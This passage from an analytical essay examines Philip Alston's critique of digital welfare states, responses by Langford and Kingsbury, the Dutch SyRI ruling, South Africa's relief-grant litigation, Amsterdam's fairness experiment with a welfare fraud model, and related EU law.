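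Finally, Alston proposes reversing the purpose of the digital welfare state. He says governments should start by asking how technology could turn existing or larger welfare budgets into a higher standard of living for the poor, better care and more effective help with finding work. He complains that "astonishingly little attention" has gone to this question, but he gives it only one paragraph himself, with no example of a system that does what he wants.

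### Langford's objections

Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, accepts much of Alston's argument. He agrees that governments automate mainly to save money and work more efficiently, and he finds it useful to connect new technologies of control with older policies of cutting welfare. He disagrees with Alston about evidence and comparison.

Langford warns against cherry-picking, which he considers common in human rights research. His example is Ontario, where Alston reported the errors of 2015 but not what happened afterwards. Alston's defence that digital welfare already had enough cheerleaders justifies his choice of subject, but not telling only the worst part of a case. It also doesn't help an official decide whether a new system would be better than the old one.

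Langford also thinks that critics of automation risk romanticising a "human/e state". Welfare offices used rules, lists and forms to control and exclude people long before they had computers, and Norway was already calculating housing benefits fully automatically in 1972. Alston is aware of this. He cites the legal scholar Charles Reich, who wrote in the 1960s that American welfare recipients faced controls that other citizens did not. He also criticised the human decision-makers in Britain who reviewed disputed benefit claims and rarely changed the result. But he says that today's systems burden claimants more than earlier ones often did, and he doesn't measure the earlier burden.

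The hardest objection for Alston is that machine error has to be weighed against human error. Officials can be biased, careless or lazy, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as an algorithm's. Langford would therefore try to minimise the total danger, whatever its source. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 8 out of every 100 eligible applicants and a program wrongly refuses 5 (invented figures). The program is better by this standard. But if those five are always people with worn fingerprints, the program will refuse them every time they apply, whereas some of the eight refused by caseworkers might succeed with a different official.

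Langford describes Alston's approach as a "Pareto-optimization logic", in which greater efficiency must leave no individual worse off. The program in the example fails that test if it refuses even one person whom a caseworker would have paid. This is the real disagreement between them. A rights lawyer can reasonably argue that fewer mistakes on average don't help someone who has lost her income, but rejecting the program would leave more people without money they are owed. The conflict eases if staff can quickly overrule the program. Either way, a government needs to know how often its caseworkers were wrong, and Alston gives no figures for that.

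Langford wants claimants to have technology of their own. During Robodebt, campaigners built a website that automated complaints, and an application called JustBot helps people apply to the European Court of Human Rights. It is therefore odd that Shubha Ghosh, reviewing the essay for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, stresses Langford's scepticism about the "potentially luddite tendencies" of human rights law. Langford complains that human rights advocates use too little technology, but he shares many of their fears about the state. He later questioned, in *Alston and Artificial Intelligence*, the sharp line Alston draws between technology that frees people and technology that represses them. That line is hard to draw for Aadhaar, where the same fingerprint check can give one person access to benefits and deny it to another.

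### Kingsbury on lawyers and designers

Benedict Kingsbury, Alston's colleague at NYU, wrote his paper for *The Struggle for Human Rights* (2021), a book in Alston's honour edited by Bhuta, Hoffmann and colleagues. He asks why lawyers and software designers so often fail to understand each other, and finds that they reason in opposite directions. A human rights lawyer begins with a principle that applies to everyone and works down to hard cases, while a designer begins with a "use case", a description of one user pursuing one goal. A use case for a cash machine lists each step of a withdrawal and each exception, such as an empty account, and programmers then write code for exactly those steps.

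The Universal Credit payday problem arose because the system's designers did not account for employers who pay early. This complicates Alston's emphasis on political choice, because the original omission looks like an oversight. The political choice came later, when the government knew about the problem and still defended it in court.

Kingsbury also sees that use cases can mislead the public, because a politician can justify a system with one attractive purpose, such as preventing fraud, and not mention the more controversial things it will later make possible. He doubts that most developers are cynical about this, and he suggests human rights training for those who work for government. Early training would help, because lawsuits usually come late and courts very rarely undo a finished system. Alston's proposal to design systems with claimants could also help, since claimants can describe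 the awkward cases before anyone writes the code.

Kingsbury adds that some of the dispute has little to do with computers. People disagree about whether Britain can or should keep the welfare state it built in the 1940s, which Alston firmly supports. A reader who wants lower benefits and stricter conditions could accept everything Alston says about faulty software and still reject his view of the cuts.

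Alston has continued to address this problem since leaving his UN post. His 2024 textbook, *International Human Rights*, covers the growing role of private companies and the effects of new technologies on human rights work, including fact-finding, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *New Casebook* (2024). Its chapter on critics of the human rights movement reprints the historian Samuel Moyn's argument that human rights do not address material inequality, and includes the political scientist Beth Simmons's finding that human rights treaties can improve how governments behave, depending on domestic conditions (Alston, 2024). If both are right, human rights law could make a digital welfare system lawful, open and accurate, but voters would still have to decide how far it should narrow the gap between rich and poor.

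## What courts, governments and experiments have shown since 2019

Within days of presenting his report to the General Assembly in October 2019, Alston put part of its argument to a Dutch court. The case concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), a fraud-detection system he had cited in the report. Privacy groups, a lawyers' association and two prominent writers had sued the state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union later joined them.

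### How SyRI picked people out

Dutch authorities were matching welfare records long before the law authorizing SyRI took effect in January 2014. A project called Waterproof, launched in 2005, compared water use with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Very low use at a claimant's registered address can mean that she lives with someone elsewhere, which would reduce her benefit.

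According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to combine their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, debts, pensions, benefits and past fines. A foundation working for the minister merged the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the data through a risk model. The model added points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and flagged everyone whose total passed a threshold. One example the state gave was a person who receives social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for a married couple.

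The foundation then restored the names of the people it had picked out and sent their data to government analysts, who looked for errors and decided who deserved a "risk report". A report meant that someone was worth investigating, and an authority could not impose a penalty based on it alone. But the report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

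The minister announced each SyRI project in the official gazette, and councils could choose to send residents a standard letter. But nobody had to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report named them. Residents could ask to see their entries in the register, but they would first have to suspect that they had been entered.

The state used SyRI only in what it called problem districts in places such as Rotterdam and Haarlem. At the hearing on 29 October 2019, the judges asked why. The state's lawyer conceded that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in these areas, but said the larger number of people on benefits was reason enough. The lawyer also defended keeping the warning signs secret, saying that people might leave their taps running if they knew water use was one of them. This account comes from CHRGJ's *Profiling the Poor in the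 Dutch Welfare State* (2019), by Christiaan van Veen, who had worked on Alston's submission and so was not a neutral observer.

### Alston's brief and the judgment

Alston submitted an amicus curiae brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case, in the SyRI litigation. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes the original complaint as a fairly mainstream privacy action, which the union and then Alston widened to cover the treatment of people on benefits. Alston argued that SyRI threatened the right to social security as well as privacy. Leijten's *The Dutch SyRI Case* summarises the brief as arguing that few welfare recipients commit fraud, so the rest have a right not to be singled out for unusually intrusive monitoring. Alston also objected that the public cannot scrutinise a secret method. According to DutchNews.nl's *UN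 rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019), he further objected that the system appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities.

Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state* quotes Alston as calling SyRI "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door" in an area. The comparison is fair about how many people SyRI checked, but less fair about what each of them went through, since the foundation worked with coded data and had to destroy its files within four weeks of passing on the hits. But a visit from an inspector at least lets people know they are being checked and ask why.

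The court ruled on 5 February 2020, relying on article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference is provided for by law, serves a recognised aim such as the country's economic wellbeing, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To decide whether it is necessary, a court asks whether the measure is proportionate and whether something less intrusive would do. There must be a fair balance between the public benefit and the invasion of private life.

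The court accepted much of the state's case. It agreed that fraud damages the solidarity on which social security depends, and that governments should use new technology to fight it. The claimants had not disputed the state's figures, which included €153 million of social security fraud and at least half a billion euros of welfare fraud. They argued that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. The court also rejected the claim that SyRI collected data at random, and accepted that the state was not using deep learning at the time, although the law would have allowed it.

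The state lost because of secrecy and weak safeguards. It refused to disclose the risk model or the warning signs, so the judges could not check its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and a person named in a risk report could hardly defend herself against it. SyRI could draw on so much data that the court found it hard to imagine any personal data it could not use. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it started. Each participating authority decided only whether its own data were needed, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted largely of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The court found that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to strike a fair balance, and declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

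The court accepted that SyRI might make links based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background, but it could not tell whether this was happening because it could not see the model. It added that using such a system only in problem districts is not necessarily disproportionate. It did not decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law, or whether SyRI violated the right to a fair trial.

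The court did not rule on the right to social security either. Leijten, who teaches constitutional law at Leiden, explains that Dutch courts cannot test acts of parliament against the constitution and generally cannot apply international social rights directly, so privacy was the easier basis for the case. She regrets that the focus on privacy drew attention away from the social rights questions, because social security also requires openness and equal treatment.

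In Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, Alston called the SyRI decision "a clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems, and a strong precedent. It was a clear victory over secret profiling, but the court's reasoning leaves room for a successor to SyRI that uses less data, publishes the warning signs it looks for and has an independent reviewer. The judgment mentions Alston's support for the discrimination argument, but the claimants had already raised the secrecy and the lack of safeguards, so it would be wrong to credit the result to his brief.

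Rotterdam had already abandoned its SyRI trial in the summer of 2019, and Privacy First, one of the claimants, says several municipalities stopped under pressure from the lawsuit. The government did not appeal the ruling. But the court left in force a separate provision that lets authorities share data to fight fraud, and it refused to make the state release its old risk models or destroy all the data it had collected. The ruling also did not cover Dutch cities' own fraud models.

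### South Africa's relief grant

Section 27 of South Africa's constitution guarantees the right to social security, so courts there can enforce it directly. This made it possible to challenge an automated welfare system on the grounds Alston cared about most.

The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for working-age adults with no income. It paid R350 a month at first and has paid R370 since April 2024. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Twala (2025) describes how software vetted them in the High Court's judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The software checked each applicant against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register, and checked with the banks how much money had gone into the applicant's account that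 month. If the total exceeded R624, the agency refused the grant. If the databases and the bank disagreed, the bank check prevailed.

Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to pass on to their mother. The bank check can't identify what the money is for, so it counts the R700 as her income and she loses that month's grant. She may appeal, but the rules bar new evidence, so she can't show where the money went.

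The database checks had a different flaw, which was that people stayed on the lists long after they had stopped working or studying. The judge recorded that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable. Researchers at the University of Cape Town's labour research unit estimated in 2021 that out-of-date employment data could wrongly exclude 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Their projection was for an earlier version of the grant, so it does not give the current error rate.

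The Treasury argued that a scheme this large needs safeguards against fraud and waste, and that no other test could show individual income as reliably as the bank check. It also said the country could not afford a wider grant. Judge Leonard Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but said they must be reasonable and fair. On 23 January 2025 he ruled that online-only applications, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unconstitutional. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit, and to explain how it would pay the 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants who went unpaid each month.

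Twala went further than the Dutch judges by ruling on the government's motives. He found that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. His main evidence was that it had budgeted for only 10.5 million people while accepting that more than 18.3 million qualified, and could not give a good reason for the gap. If this finding stands, it will strongly support Alston's view that governments can use technology to cut welfare without openly deciding to do so.

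The state appealed. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that the wider grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones or digital skills. They had still not ruled on 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 but has put off a permanent income support policy until the court rules.

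allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) treats the case as one about AI. But the checks Twala describes are data matching and a fixed income limit, much like the methods behind Robodebt.

The same grant is the best counterexample to Alston's gloomier predictions. The government set it up within months of the start of the pandemic, and more than 16 million poor people benefited in its early stages, when most applications were electronic but the rules still allowed other ways to apply. It would have been very hard to enrol so many people that quickly on paper. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, after the government cut the income limit and made applications online-only. Because it made both changes at the same time, these figures do not show how much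 of the fall the technology caused.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build what SyRI's designers had not: a welfare fraud model that the city could explain, that treated groups fairly, and that would lead to fewer people being investigated while finding a higher share of incorrect applications. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyses the results. Lighthouse worked on the story with MIT Technology Review, which published it as *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025).

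The city handed over its documents and code as soon as Lighthouse asked, and later ran the journalists' tests on its own confidential data. Other authorities had been far less careful. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

The Amsterdam model was trained on past investigations. It scored each applicant using 15 facts about the application, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was referred to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The training data were a weak point because more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. The city also admitted that the labels were partly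 subjective.

To test for bias, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
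| Wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows show bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last row shows bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Both can be true because the groups differ in the share of applications that needed investigation. The figures imply that this share was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants, by the city's own labels.

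Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of the applications that need investigation and 30 per cent of those that don't, in both groups. Out of 100 non-Dutch applicants, it correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags 12, so a quarter of its flags are mistakes. Out of 100 Dutch applicants, it correctly flags about 28 and wrongly flags about 16, so more than a third are mistakes. While the underlying rates differ, no adjustment can make an imperfect model equal on every measure at once, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters.

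Amsterdam chose the option in the second row of the table, so that each group would bear an equal share of unjustified investigations. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases where people with non-Western nationalities had done nothing wrong and to cases where people with Western nationalities had done something wrong. This almost removed the gap between the two groups. But it made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

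From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications, and this time the flags had real consequences. The bias returned in a different form, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved it in late November. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the remaining biases, but even a fair model would have been hard to defend if it created extra work without better results.

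Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have corrected. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. Three months in one city can't prove that a fair model is impossible, and Lighthouse notes that Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

Alston had suggested that agencies can identify bias and counteract it. Amsterdam identified bias in its model through unusually thorough testing, but its correction worked only for the groups and the measure it had chosen, and did not last when the city used the model on new applicants. The tests also compared the model with human decisions, as Langford had wanted. Caseworkers were biased too. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. The first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the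 caseworkers were.

### What the law requires

Some of Alston's recommendations overlap with binding law. SyRI had the legal basis he wants for every system but still failed in court, because the legislation contained too little detail about how the system worked or who would check it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, prohibits, with some exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It also requires an impact assessment for data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Dutch state had carried out one assessment for SyRI as a whole before the regulation applied. The Hague court did not accept the state's reasons for not assessing each project.

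The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is also binding. It classes AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and Lighthouse notes that high-risk systems will have to be registered with the European Commission. The act places duties on the companies that supply these systems as well as the authorities that use them. This partly meets Alston's call for a legal duty on companies, though it does not show that he influenced the act.

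The act has two gaps from Alston's point of view. It gives claimants no right to apply offline, a right Twala's order would give South Africans if it is upheld on appeal. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a program that averaged incomes as Robodebt did would probably fall outside the act, even if it produced many false debts.
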